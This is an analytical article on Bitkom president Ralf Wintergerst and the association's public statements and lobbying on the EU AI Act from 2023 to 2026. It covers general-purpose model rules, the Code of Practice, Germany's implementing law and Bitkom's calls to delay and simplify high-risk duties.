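# Ralf Wintergerst, Bitkom and the EU AI Act

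## Who Wintergerst and Bitkom are, and what the AI Act requires

Ralf Wintergerst is a German executive who runs Giesecke+Devrient (G+D), a security technology company in Munich. Since June 2023 he has also been president of Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, which lobbies in Berlin and Brussels on behalf of more than 2,200 companies. The laws it lobbies on include the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans came first, duties for developers of large AI models followed in 2025, and a further set of rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

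### Wintergerst's career

Wintergerst has spent most of his working life at Giesecke+Devrient (G+D). He studied business administration, took master's degrees in management and in politics, philosophy and economics, and wrote a doctoral thesis on corporate governance in Munich, according to AIDAQ's speaker profile, *Dr Ralf Wintergerst*. He joined G+D in 1998 and its management board in 2013, as head of the banknote business, according to FF News' *Ralf Wintergerst, Giesecke + Devrient*. On 1 November 2016 he succeeded Walter Schlebusch as chief executive, and Giesecke & Devrient (2016), as the company then spelled its name, presented the choice as a matter of continuity.

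G+D prints banknotes, builds the machines that count and sort them, and sells payment cards, SIM technology and identity documents. In May 2024, when it announced a new management board under Wintergerst, Giesecke+Devrient reported that its sales had passed three billion euros for the first time in 2023. The company's entry in Germany's public register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists about 14,500 employees and three divisions: Digital Security, Financial Platforms and Currency Technology. G+D does not make its money from large AI models, so Wintergerst's comments on the rules for such models are mostly about other members' business. The work of Veridos, the group's identity subsidiary, is closer to what the Act regulates, since the Act's strictest duties extend to biometrics and border control.

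Wintergerst had represented G+D on Bitkom's presidium, its leading body, since 2019. He was unanimously elected president on 20 June 2023 (Bitkom, 2023), succeeding Achim Berg, who had served the maximum of three terms. Berg was still president six days earlier, when the European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act and he warned that it must not become a "KI-Verhinderungs-Act", an act for preventing AI (Bitkom, 2023). In his first statement as president, Wintergerst named the digitalisation of the state, competitiveness, digital sovereignty and cybersecurity as the most important topics, and did not mention AI.

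Bitkom (2025) reported that he was unanimously elected for a second time on 24 June 2025, which extended his term by two years to mid-2027. He has kept both jobs. Giesecke+Devrient presented him as Group CEO when it announced a record order intake in April 2026, and Bitkom's *COP31* (2026), a press release of 9 November on the UN climate conference, includes his statement on behalf of the association.

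### How Bitkom works and who speaks for it

Bitkom was founded in 1999, according to *Bitkom-Präsident Dr. Ralf Wintergerst*, an interview summary by the German IT company Bechtle. At the end of 2024 it had 2,286 member companies. According to Bitkom's *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2025), its first transparency report, 82.7 percent of them (about 1,890) have their headquarters in Germany, 8.1 percent elsewhere in Europe, 6.3 percent (about 144) in the United States and 0.4 percent in China. Members include more than 1,300 medium-sized firms, about 750 startups and nearly all of the global technology groups. Ordinary members must have a seat or a permanent establishment in Germany.

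The members' assembly is Bitkom's highest body and elects the main board, changes the statutes and sets the fees. Each ordinary member has one vote, whatever its size. The presidium has up to 16 seats. The president and up to four vice-presidents form the executive committee, which legally represents Bitkom. More than 100 working groups and committees produce the policy papers, and any member may send people to them.

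Three people appear repeatedly in Bitkom's statements on AI. Wintergerst, the president, is an elected executive from a member company. Bernhard Rohleder, the managing director (*Hauptgeschäftsführer*), heads the permanent staff. Susanne Dehmel sits on the executive board (*Geschäftsleitung*), the tier of management below Rohleder. The president gives most of the press conferences, but other presidium members, Rohleder and his colleagues on the executive board also appear, so a statement attributed only to Bitkom may come from any of them.

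Nearly all of Bitkom's income comes from its members. Its *Gewinn- und Verlustrechnung* (profit and loss account) for 2025 shows 15.8 million euros in membership fees and 3.1 million in levies that members pay towards Bitkom's membership of the BDI, the Federation of German Industries. Sales and other operating income added about 1.1 million. In the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), Bitkom declared lobbying expenses of between 5.15 and 5.16 million euros for the same year, about a quarter of its income.

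The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) lists the previous year's figure as just under 5 million, with the equivalent of 25 full-time posts. It also lists 258 people who lobby for Bitkom. The association employs 106 people, so at least 150 of the 258 are not its employees. Some of these are managers of member companies who sit on the presidium, such as Thomas Saueressig of the software group SAP and Olaf May of Samsung.

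### Whom Bitkom represents

Bitkom's membership invites the suspicion that its largest members, particularly the American technology groups, decide its positions, while the many small German firms mainly add to the member count. Bitkom says that it represents the common interests of the German digital economy, not those of single companies, and that the number of members and the wide spread of fees make it independent of any one of them. The rule of one member, one vote also supports this claim.

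The fee figures only partly support this. The 100 largest payers, about 4 percent of the membership, contribute just under half of all fees. Based on the 2024 accounts, they pay an average of just under 78,000 euros each, while the other members pay about 3,600. No single company dominates at that level, so Bitkom's claim to be independent of individual members looks sound. But the spread of fees does not establish that Bitkom is independent of a hundred large companies that want the same thing. The figures also do not show what share of fees comes from American companies, because Bitkom breaks down fees by company size and reports where members are headquartered only by number of members.

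Under Bitkom's *Beitragsordnung* (2025), the fee rules in force since 2026, a company pays at least 2,000 euros a year plus a percentage of its turnover. That percentage falls in steps from 0.05 to 0.001 as turnover grows. A company with a relevant turnover of 10 million euros pays 5,500 euros, while one with a billion pays 128,500, about 23 times as much on 100 times the turnover. Either may pay less if a calculation based on the number of employees gives a lower sum.

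The same rules set a minimum fee for what Bitkom calls "Global Players". Groups with worldwide sales of at least 50 billion euros will pay at least 50,000 euros, and those above 100 billion at least 100,000, with the increase phased in until 2029. The minimum makes sense only if some of these groups had been paying less, presumably because they book little of their turnover through their German members. They will now pay more, but 100,000 euros is still only about 0.6 percent of Bitkom's fee income.

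Bitkom's presidium has a similar makeup. Of the 16 people on the presidium that took office in June 2025, six work for German subsidiaries or branches of foreign groups: Microsoft, Accenture, Samsung, Nokia, Vodafone and Telefónica. Only Microsoft has its headquarters in the United States, though Accenture, based in Dublin, has American roots. Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple have no seat. The other ten members come from companies based in Germany, including SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Bosch and the defence technology firm Helsing.

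The number of members of each kind shows that American companies could not come close to carrying a vote in the members' assembly by themselves, and that Bitkom has many small German firms to lose if its positions drift too far from their interests. It cannot show who sends staff to the working group on AI, who writes the first draft of a position paper, or whose objection is enough to stop one. A company with a large policy department can attend every meeting, while a software firm with 20 employees probably cannot.

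Membership numbers are also a poor guide to resources. BITMi, an association of small and medium-sized IT companies, has about 2,500 members, slightly more than Bitkom. It declared lobbying expenses of 150,000 to 160,000 euros for 2025 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), while Bitkom spent more than thirty times as much.

The AI Act is also a difficult case on which to test the suspicion of American influence. The presidium elected in 2023 included the head of Microsoft's German subsidiary and Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, a German company that was then developing its own large language models. Both had reason to want light duties for such models, so one would expect a Bitkom paper to ask for them with or without American influence. A better test would be a subject on which German and American members want opposite things, such as a preference for European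 cloud providers in public procurement.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act takes a risk-based approach, imposing heavier duties on more dangerous uses of AI. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it at work. Many everyday applications, such as spam filters, carry hardly any duties.

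At the top of the scale, the Act as adopted in 2024 bans practices including social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause serious harm, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools, with narrow exceptions.

High-risk AI systems are legal but face the strictest duties of any permitted use. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of the sensitive fields listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border control. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical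 documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate and secure before it goes on sale.

Much of the argument between industry and lawmakers has been about which applications belong in this class. In June 2023 Berg called the risk-based approach "gut und richtig" (good and right), but said it would become absurd if almost half of AI applications counted as high-risk.

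The AI Act also imposes lighter duties on transparency. Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026), a press release of 31 July, lists those that became binding on 2 August. Chatbots must be recognisable as AI. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in machine-readable form, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. AI-written texts that inform the public on matters of public interest must also be disclosed as such, unless a human has reviewed the content and someone takes editorial responsibility. People must also be told when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric features.

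The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which most people called foundation models in the 2023 debate. It treats them separately because they can perform many tasks and go into many products, so their risk can't be judged by a single use. Providers must document the model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright compliance policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

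Providers of the most capable models have further duties because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers these models may pose. They must test the model for these dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may include a model below the threshold. Providers of GPAI models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 as one way to show that they comply.

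Harmonised standards serve a similar purpose for high-risk systems. The Act requires, for example, that a system have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify how to measure it. European standards bodies turn such requirements into technical specifications, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to have met the matching duty. EU product law, including the rules behind the CE mark, has worked this way for decades. Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what the law demands and then defend its interpretation to the authorities. A delay in the standards therefore affects industry almost as much as the text of the law does.

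The original timetable was based on the assumption that the standards would be ready in time. On 7 May 2026, the EU institutions reached political agreement on the AI omnibus, a package of amendments that changed that timetable for high-risk systems and removed duplicate testing and documentation for machinery.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
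| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; fines for breaches of these and of the GPAI duties |
| December 2026 | End of the grace period for machine-readable marking by generative systems already in use |
| Postponed by the omnibus | High-risk duties, originally due on 2 August 2026 (Annex III) and 2 August 2027 (Annex I) |

In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of GPAI models for breaching their obligations under the Act. Those obligations had already applied for a year, and developers took on no new ones that month.

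## Public statements, 2023 to 2026: general-purpose models, adoption and German implementation

### The 2023 dispute over general-purpose models

When Wintergerst took office in June 2023, the EU institutions were starting to negotiate the final text of the AI Act. The hardest question was how to treat GPAI models, which were called "foundation models" in that year's debate. The European Parliament wanted legal duties for the companies that develop them. In November, Germany, France and Italy instead proposed binding self-regulation, under which developers would help write the rules for models rather than having the Act set them. Wintergerst sided with the three governments.

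On 9 October 2023, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz and President Emmanuel Macron met for talks that included the Act, Wintergerst warned in Bitkom's *AI Act* (2023) that treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk would drive AI developers out of the EU. He also opposed separate rules for foundation models, such as making their providers liable for applications that others build on them. On 23 November, in Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), he called tiered duties for such models an "Irrweg" (a wrong turn) because they would depend on a model's size, which he said was no measure of its risk. On 5 December, the day before what could be the last round of negotiations, he argued in Bitkom's *Europe on the brink of setting a decisive course for artificial intelligence* (2023) that rigid rules would quickly become obsolete.

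The objection to size as a criterion was reasonable, and others shared it. KI Bundesverband, the German AI Association, represents nearly 400 AI companies. Its paper *EU AI Act* (2023) questioned a threshold based on computing power, which tends to rise with a model's size, and pointed to a trend towards smaller models that need less hardware. These weaknesses are a reason to look for a better measure, but they do not show that models should carry no duties of their own, and KI Bundesverband did not draw that conclusion. The Act as adopted also reduces the problem by allowing exceptions for models above and below its threshold.

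Wintergerst put his point about foresight more strongly as the talks went on. In November he said that providers could not foresee and fully prevent the effects of applications built on their models, which is hard to dispute. By 5 December he was saying that this made effective risk assessment and mitigation impossible. That does not follow, because a developer can test, for example, whether a model helps people write malware without knowing who its customers will be. His argument is strongest against the liability he had warned of in October, since a developer cannot police how a customer's recruitment software ranks applicants.

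The main argument for placing duties on providers was that only the developer knows what went into a model and can test it thoroughly before release. Without such duties, a small company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model has to answer for a component it cannot inspect. Robert Kilian, a board member of KI Bundesverband, called a fair distribution of the regulatory burden along the value chain a precondition for broad industrial use. Many of Bitkom's members are presumably downstream companies that build on others' models, but Wintergerst said little about their need for information in his three statements.

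Wintergerst had good reason to worry about outdated rules, given how quickly models were changing. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission amend the computing threshold without reopening the whole law. But KI Bundesverband pointed out at the time that criteria that need constant adjustment leave companies unsure of their legal position. Wintergerst wanted rules that change with the technology, and by May 2024 he was also asking for lasting legal certainty, which is difficult to combine with such rules.

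Wintergerst presented binding self-regulation as the way to get adaptable rules. Companies, researchers, associations and civil society would agree on requirements for models, which might include technical documentation, ethical principles or safety standards. He stressed that this did not mean no rules. But he left out the details that matter most to a company that depends on a developer's documentation: who would check compliance, and what would happen to a developer that refused to take part or broke the rules.

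### The deal of December 2023 and who said what

The negotiators reached a political agreement in the night of 8 December 2023 that included legal duties for GPAI models. Bitkom (2023) harshly criticised the deal the next day. Its managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, rather than Wintergerst, called it a "politischer Schaufenster-Erfolg" ("a political showcase success" in Bitkom's translation) at the expense of business and society.

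Rohleder's main complaint was that the Act would now regulate GPAI models as a technology, regardless of their use. He welcomed the agreement's codes of practice as a form of mandatory self-regulation, but objected that they would cover only a small part of the requirements, while the law fixed the rest.

KI Bundesverband welcomed the same agreement a day later. It valued having a single legal framework before the 2024 European elections and noted that the deal was in some respects milder than the Parliament's original position. It still had doubts about the computing threshold, and Kilian regretted the lack of a commitment to fund AI research. Both associations were judging an outline, as the final text was not yet available. They disliked some of the same provisions, but their different tones show that the German AI industry had no single view of the deal.

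The public statements by Bitkom's leading figures divide as follows.

| Date | Subject | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October, 23 November and 5 December 2023 | Negotiations on the AI Act | Wintergerst |
| 9 December 2023 | Political agreement on the Act | Rohleder |
| 30 January, 13 March, 21 May and 31 July 2024 | German approval, adoption and entry into force | Wintergerst |
| 10 July 2025 | Code of Practice | Dehmel |
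| 11 February 2026 | Cabinet draft of the German implementing law | Wintergerst |
| 7 May 2026 | AI omnibus | Dehmel |
| 9 June 2026 | German AI Security Institute | Dehmel |
| 11 June 2026 | Bundestag vote on the implementing law | Dehmel |
| 31 July 2026 | Transparency duties | Wintergerst |

Press statements are good evidence of the position Bitkom took in public, what it emphasised and who spoke for it. They are weaker evidence of the speakers' personal views, since press offices usually draft the quotations. They also cannot show what Bitkom pressed for hardest in private, or whether it changed anyone's mind. For instance, Wintergerst endorsed the German, French and Italian proposal after the three governments had presented it, so his endorsement does not show that Bitkom helped shape it.

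In the Lobbyregister's *Konkretisierung des AI Acts auf EU-Ebene* (2026), Bitkom lists the drafting of the Code of Practice among the subjects of its work with federal policymakers. This work does not appear in its press releases, and Bitkom did not mention it when commenting on the finished Code.

### The Code of Practice and the turn to capabilities

From late 2024, while the Code of Practice was being drafted, the debate shifted from whether models should be regulated to how strict the rules should be.

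In April 2025 Bitkom and 14 other associations, from countries including France, Spain and Poland, signed *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, a joint letter on the third draft of the Code. They called the draft encouraging but insufficient, and asked for fewer reporting obligations and for clarity on companies that modify someone else's model or fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). They did not identify any clause they wanted to delete or rewrite.

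Two months later, Bitkom made much more specific proposals in chapter 5 of *AI Act Simplification* (2025), a position paper whose other chapters deal mainly with high-risk systems. It recommended that a company modifying a model should count as a GPAI provider only if the change was substantial and resulted in a new model with general-purpose capabilities. Bitkom also wanted the Commission to review the threshold for GPAI models at least once a year and the one for systemic risk every six months. It asked for extra time for companies that signed the Code, because the Code was late but the duties were still due to apply from 2 August 2025.

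In the paper, Bitkom recommended that direct assessment of dangerous capabilities should complement or replace the computing threshold for systemic risk as evaluation methods mature. Its examples of such capabilities were the development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy.

The 2025 proposal keeps Wintergerst's 2023 objection that size is a poor measure of risk, though Bitkom conceded in a footnote that training compute could be "a useful first filter" for identifying GPAI models. But it drops his November 2023 position that the Act should assess risk by application, including for foundation models. Under the proposal, a model with certain capabilities would carry extra duties before anyone had put it to use.

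Bitkom may still have preferred to have no GPAI chapter when it made the proposal. The chapter was already law by 2025, and an association can suggest improvements to a rule it would rather not have. Bitkom also described the change as long-term and did not say whether it expected a capabilities test to cover more or fewer models. Even so, the proposal makes sense only if one can assess a model's dangers without knowing all its uses, which Wintergerst had denied on 5 December 2023.

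The Commission published the finished Code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts had written it, with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties. Susanne Dehmel, of Bitkom's executive board, gave a mixed response in Bitkom's *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025). Bitkom saw a chance of more legal certainty and found the text simpler and closer to the Act than the early drafts. It also liked the safety rules' focus on results, which lets providers choose their methods. Dehmel criticised the bureaucracy and the open-ended duty on providers of very capable models to keep looking for conceivable new risks. She said there were hardly any established methods for some of these risks, such as those to society or fundamental rights.

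That criticism is a narrower and more convincing version of the 2023 argument about foresight. A duty to test for known dangers is easier to comply with than a duty to search for unknown ones, because the provider can tell when it has finished. But Bitkom was also asking for both freedom to choose methods and precise instructions that remove doubt, and these requests conflict.

Dehmel's warning of new legal uncertainty for European AI providers also needs some qualification. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Code's chapter on safety and security matters only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. Most of those providers are American. In a second notice with the same title, the Commission explained that it could enforce the GPAI rules against models already on the market only from August 2027.

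Industry, researchers and civil society all contributed to the finished Code, as Wintergerst had asked in 2023. Unlike his proposal, the Code rests on duties fixed in law, which also bind providers that do not sign it.

By June 2026 Bitkom had gone further in accepting that models themselves can be dangerous. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) called for a German institute, patterned on Britain's, to test the most advanced models for cyber capabilities, misuse to develop weapons of mass destruction, mass manipulation and loss of human control. It cited the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, as evidence that Germany was badly prepared. Bitkom proposed giving the institute at least 100 million euros for its first two years and at least 75 million a year after that.

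*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to set up such an institute. The next day, Dehmel said on Bitkom's behalf that it should focus on new systemic risks to Germany's security and sovereignty (Bitkom, 2026).

Bitkom now supports public money for the kind of risk assessment that its president once called impossible. It still wants the institute to have no regulatory powers, and expects developers to give it access to unreleased models voluntarily in return for the benefit of its expertise. Bitkom's position has clearly changed, but it is unknown whether Wintergerst has changed his own mind, since neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 one is in his name and the accompanying statements are Dehmel's.

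### From contesting the law to applying it

Wintergerst's tone had changed much earlier, once the German government decided to accept the December deal. In a response published on 30 January 2024, he said that Germany's expected approval would probably end the "Hängepartie" (the long wait for a decision) and could give companies the legal certainty they urgently needed (Bitkom, 2024). He added that what mattered now was how the EU and national authorities interpreted and applied the rules. He did not repeat his demand to leave models out of the law.

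Wintergerst took the same position in his later statements. On 13 March, the day of the Parliament's vote, he asked in Bitkom's *Beim AI Act sind noch viele Fragen offen* (2024) that the AI Office, the Commission's new supervisor for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, keep the requirements for them practical and light on bureaucracy. On 21 May, when the member states gave their final approval, he called for a German implementing law in Bitkom's *AI Act nimmt letzte Hürde* (2024). In his last statement of this series, issued on 31 July, the day before the Act entered into force, he warned against a new "Hängepartie" (drawn-out uncertainty), this time over implementation, and wanted the AI Office to consult industry on the GPAI requirements (Bitkom, 2024).

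In October 2023, Wintergerst warned against the AI Act itself as a "Korsett" (corset) of rigid rules. By March 2024, he was applying the word to national regulation that Germany might add.

Wintergerst also changed how he used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, in his arguments. In November 2023 he cited it as a reason to take more time over the AI Act's text, because companies still faced legal uncertainty after five years under the GDPR. In March 2024 he used it to warn the German government against applying EU rules too strictly. The comparison is plausible, since both laws apply directly across the EU but depend on national authorities to enforce them. But he gave no examples of the German mistakes he had in mind.

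The change of tone was probably practical. A lobby gains little by fighting a law that its own government has agreed to support, and the Act left authorities a great deal to decide. None of the four 2024 statements retracts the earlier criticism.

### The German implementing law

The AI Act applies directly in Germany, but each member state has to name the authorities that supervise compliance. Wintergerst raised the question of a central authority in May 2024. In July he called for one, along with clear responsibilities for the other bodies involved and enough staff for all of them.

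The cabinet adopted a draft law on 11 February 2026, about six months after the Act's deadline for naming authorities. The draft gave the central role among a group of existing authorities to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecommunications and other networks. In Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), Wintergerst called this pragmatic, but he was concerned that the authorities would get only a little over 60 additional staff. He thought they could manage only by using AI extensively themselves. He also warned that the independent bodies that test many high-risk systems could become a bottleneck, as he said had happened under the EU's rules for medical devices.

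Bitkom's evidence to the Bundestag, submitted in March by policy officer Marvin Pawelczyk, was more critical. Pawelczyk (2026), in *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*, objected above all to a clause that lets each of the 16 federal states supervise AI in its own public bodies. He asked for a uniform national solution or, failing that, binding coordination. He wanted one authority to take the lead where several could act against the same company. He also asked for a safeguard against "gold-plating", the practice of adding national requirements to EU law.

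The digital ministry had already rejected both gold-plating and a new "KI-Superbehörde" (AI super-authority) in a speech published on 20 March (Bundesregierung, 2026). The law matches Bitkom's wishes on gold-plating, but that alone does not show that Bitkom brought about the result.

When the Bundestag voted on 11 June, Dehmel responded for Bitkom in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). She called the law good news for companies but warned of 16 different interpretations if the states did not work together. eco (2026), the association of the internet industry, similarly complained that the law's new coordination centre has no authority to issue instructions.

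The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) was published on 28 July and is now in force. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) took up its new tasks the next day. It is Germany's contact point for the AI Act, handles complaints and supervises AI in areas such as worker management, education and critical infrastructure. The financial regulator BaFin and other specialised authorities remain responsible for their own sectors.

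*The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes a law that organises supervision without adding substantive duties for companies. An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur supervises particularly sensitive uses, including law enforcement and border management. The Bundesnetzagentur must also run at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new systems under supervision, with priority for small and medium-sized firms and research institutions.

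Bitkom got the central authority it had asked for and a law without gold-plating, but not binding coordination. The states kept their powers over AI in their own authorities, though they may delegate supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, and Simmons & Simmons found no binding procedure for disputes between authorities. The law also did not grant Wintergerst's request for a reliable answer within 30 days in the sandboxes. Its 30-day limit, after which silence counts as approval, covers real-world tests outside the sandboxes and comes from the AI Act itself.

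### The transparency duties of August 2026

Wintergerst commented on the Act's next stage in a Bitkom press release of 31 July 2026, two days after the German law took effect. He said that the two-year transition period had in practice given companies no time to prepare for the transparency duties, because central guidelines had appeared only shortly before. He welcomed the later deadlines for high-risk systems. He expected the authorities to provide practical help, enforce the rules proportionately and coordinate their approach across Europe. He did not comment on the new fines for breaches of the GPAI rules.

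The dates support his complaint about the guidelines. The association eco noted in *Transparency Obligations for Artificial Intelligence Commence Amid Regulatory Uncertainty* (2026) that the Commission had published the final version just 13 days before the transparency duties began. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, was more positive. In BKM's press release of 6 August, *Neue Transparenzpflichten für KI in Deutschland* (2026), he called the duties an important milestone that would strengthen trust in digital content.

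Still, "no time" overstates the problem for the simpler rules. Companies had known since 2024 that they would have to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, and they hardly needed guidelines to start preparing. The complaint is stronger for machine-readable marking, where a company has to choose a technical method and risks a fine if the authorities consider it inadequate, although systems already in use had a grace period.

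## Position papers and lobbying: the calls to delay and simplify the Act

Bitkom had made a much larger complaint about late guidance in 2025, over the duties for high-risk AI systems. Companies would have to comply from August 2026, but the harmonised standards meant to show them how were far from finished. In two papers of May and June 2025, Bitkom asked for at least 24 more months. The June paper also proposed removing many provisions from the Act. Position papers are better evidence of an association's detailed demands than press statements, because its staff have to specify which articles should change and by how much.

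### The case for 24 more months

Bitkom's May paper, *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen*, deals only with standards. Bitkom thought the drafters were working too slowly and producing over-detailed "homegrown European standards" where international ones already existed, such as ISO 9001 for quality management. It wanted far fewer standards projects and a delay of at least 24 months for high-risk systems under both Annex I (regulated products) and Annex III (sensitive fields of use).

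Bitkom gave its full reasoning in the June paper that also contained its proposals on GPAI models. Most companies would rather follow a harmonised standard than interpret the Act themselves. The standards were officially due in August 2025, but JTC 21, the European committee drafting them, estimated internally that the first might not be ready before mid-2026 and the full set not before December 2026. Companies would then have to adapt their systems and train their staff. Bitkom wrote that this often takes more than 12 months for a single standard, and it expected about 35 standards. It concluded that the duties, and the fines for breaching them, should start at least 24 months later than planned.

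Bitkom was right that the standards were late. In July 2026, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) still described many of the standards and guidelines as under development. Bitkom's argument for 24 months is weaker. It took its figure of 12 months for one standard from a study led by Robert Kilian, the KI Bundesverband board member, so one industry association was relying on work from another, although the study later appeared in an academic journal. Bitkom also did not explain how it got from that figure to 24 months for 35 standards. A company might need little more than a year if it worked on all 35 at once, but would need decades if it adopted them one after another.

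The request also applied the same 24-month delay to two different deadlines, which would have moved the Annex III duties to August 2028 and the Annex I duties to August 2029. With standards complete in December 2026, a maker of recruitment software would have had about 20 months to apply them and a maker of medical devices about 32. A 12-month delay would have given the device maker the same 20 months. Device makers may well need longer, since an outside body has to assess many of their products, but Bitkom did not use this to justify the length of the delay.

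Companies can also comply without harmonised standards, as Bitkom conceded in a footnote, though this may cost them more. If standards are late, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", and companies that follow these are presumed to comply, just as they would be under harmonised standards. Bitkom wanted to delete this article because it thought the prospect of common specifications discouraged companies from investing in the standards process. That may be true, but deleting it would make companies depend even more on harmonised standards, and Bitkom wanted a delay because those standards were late.

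### Whether Wintergerst asked for a delay

Wintergerst does not appear to have called for a delay in his own words in 2025. The May and June papers list a policy officer, Janis Hecker, as the contact and the AI working group as the responsible committee.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the postponement as part of a wider package on digital law. In a statement published by Bitkom (2025), Wintergerst called the package "nicht ausreichend" (not sufficient) to clear Europe's "Regulierungsdschungel" (regulatory jungle). He did not mention the deadlines, but said that the AI Act still needed extensive improvement and that it remained unclear how its rules could fit sectors such as industry, health care and finance.

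In November 2023 Wintergerst asked for "Gründlichkeit vor Schnelligkeit" (thoroughness before speed). Bitkom published this during a debate about when the EU should adopt the Act, not when companies should have to comply, so it would be a mistake to read it as a call to delay compliance. As president he shares responsibility for Bitkom's 24-month demand, and in July 2026 he welcomed the later deadlines, but it would be wrong to quote him as having made the demand.

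### What Bitkom wanted to move, replace or delete

Bitkom's largest structural proposal concerned the regulated products covered by Annex I. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, radio equipment and (until 2026) machinery, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside existing product law. For those in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU writes AI requirements into each sector's own rules over time. Bitkom wanted to treat the whole annex like Section B, with the AI Act as the upper limit on what the sector rules could require. It also wanted to exempt cars from the high-risk requirements altogether, arguing that vehicle approval law already covers the relevant risks.

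Moving a duty into sector law weakens it only if the new sector rules require less. Exempting cars would reduce the duties, as would most of Bitkom's proposed deletions.

One of these was the EU database in which providers must register AI systems used in Annex III fields, including systems they have judged not to be high-risk. Bitkom warned that a list of sensitive uses would help malicious actors. That is a good reason to keep entries on critical infrastructure confidential, as the Act already does to some extent, but not to abolish the entries on recruitment software. Those entries could help job applicants and researchers find out what employers are using.

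Bitkom also wanted to end the authorities' access to source code because it doubted that they could keep the code safe. But under Article 74, authorities can demand a high-risk system's code only if documents and tests have not settled whether it complies, so ending this access would matter most in the hardest cases. Bitkom would also have deleted Article 92(3), which gives the Commission access to GPAI models through technical interfaces and source code. This fits badly with its proposal in the same paper to judge such models by their dangerous capabilities, which someone has to be able to test for.

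Under Article 82, a national authority can require further measures for a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Bitkom wanted compliance to be enough to sell a system anywhere in the EU, and feared that extra duties would otherwise vary by country. Such variation is a real drawback in a single market. But the article is meant to cover dangers that lawmakers failed to foresee, and Wintergerst himself had argued in 2023 that rigid rules for AI quickly become obsolete.

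Bitkom's position on the fundamental rights impact assessment hardened. Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems, including public bodies and banks that use AI for credit scoring, to assess how a system may affect people's rights. In June 2025 Bitkom wanted to let companies carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR instead, without having to notify the authorities. Bitkom's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a response to the Commission's proposal, called for the whole article to be deleted. Its supporting passage is almost the same as the 2025 version, but it says the two assessments "seem to differ in focus" rather than that they "differ in focus".

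Bitkom also proposed an Industry Advisory Council, which the Commission's AI Office would have to consult. The Act already provides for an advisory forum that includes academia and civil society, but Bitkom expected industry to have few seats there, citing a similar EU body on data policy with only three industry representatives. The council could tell the AI Office a lot about business practice. It would also guarantee companies a separate hearing, which Bitkom did not propose for any other group.

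Bitkom maintained that removing unnecessary provisions would leave the Act's core protective goals intact. The main duties of providers of high-risk systems would indeed have remained. But the database, source code access and Article 82 let people outside the company find out whether a system is safe, or act when it is not. Without them, the public would have to rely more on what providers choose to disclose.

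### Who received the proposals and who else wanted a delay

Bitkom sent its 19-page June paper to parliamentary groups and members of the Bundestag on 17 June 2025, according to *Anpassung des AI Acts* (2025) in Germany's Lobbyregister. On 15 October it sent out a 40-page paper on EU digital law, *Digital Omnibus Call for Evidence*, which repeated the 24-month demand. The Lobbyregister's *Ambitionierte Ausgestaltung des Digitalen Omnibuspakets auf EU-Ebene* (2025) lists members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and 12 federal ministries as recipients. The second mailing probably mattered more because it also went to the federal government, which, unlike the Bundestag, votes on EU laws in the Council. The register does not cover lobbying of the Commission, which drafted the omnibus, or record whether anyone read the papers.

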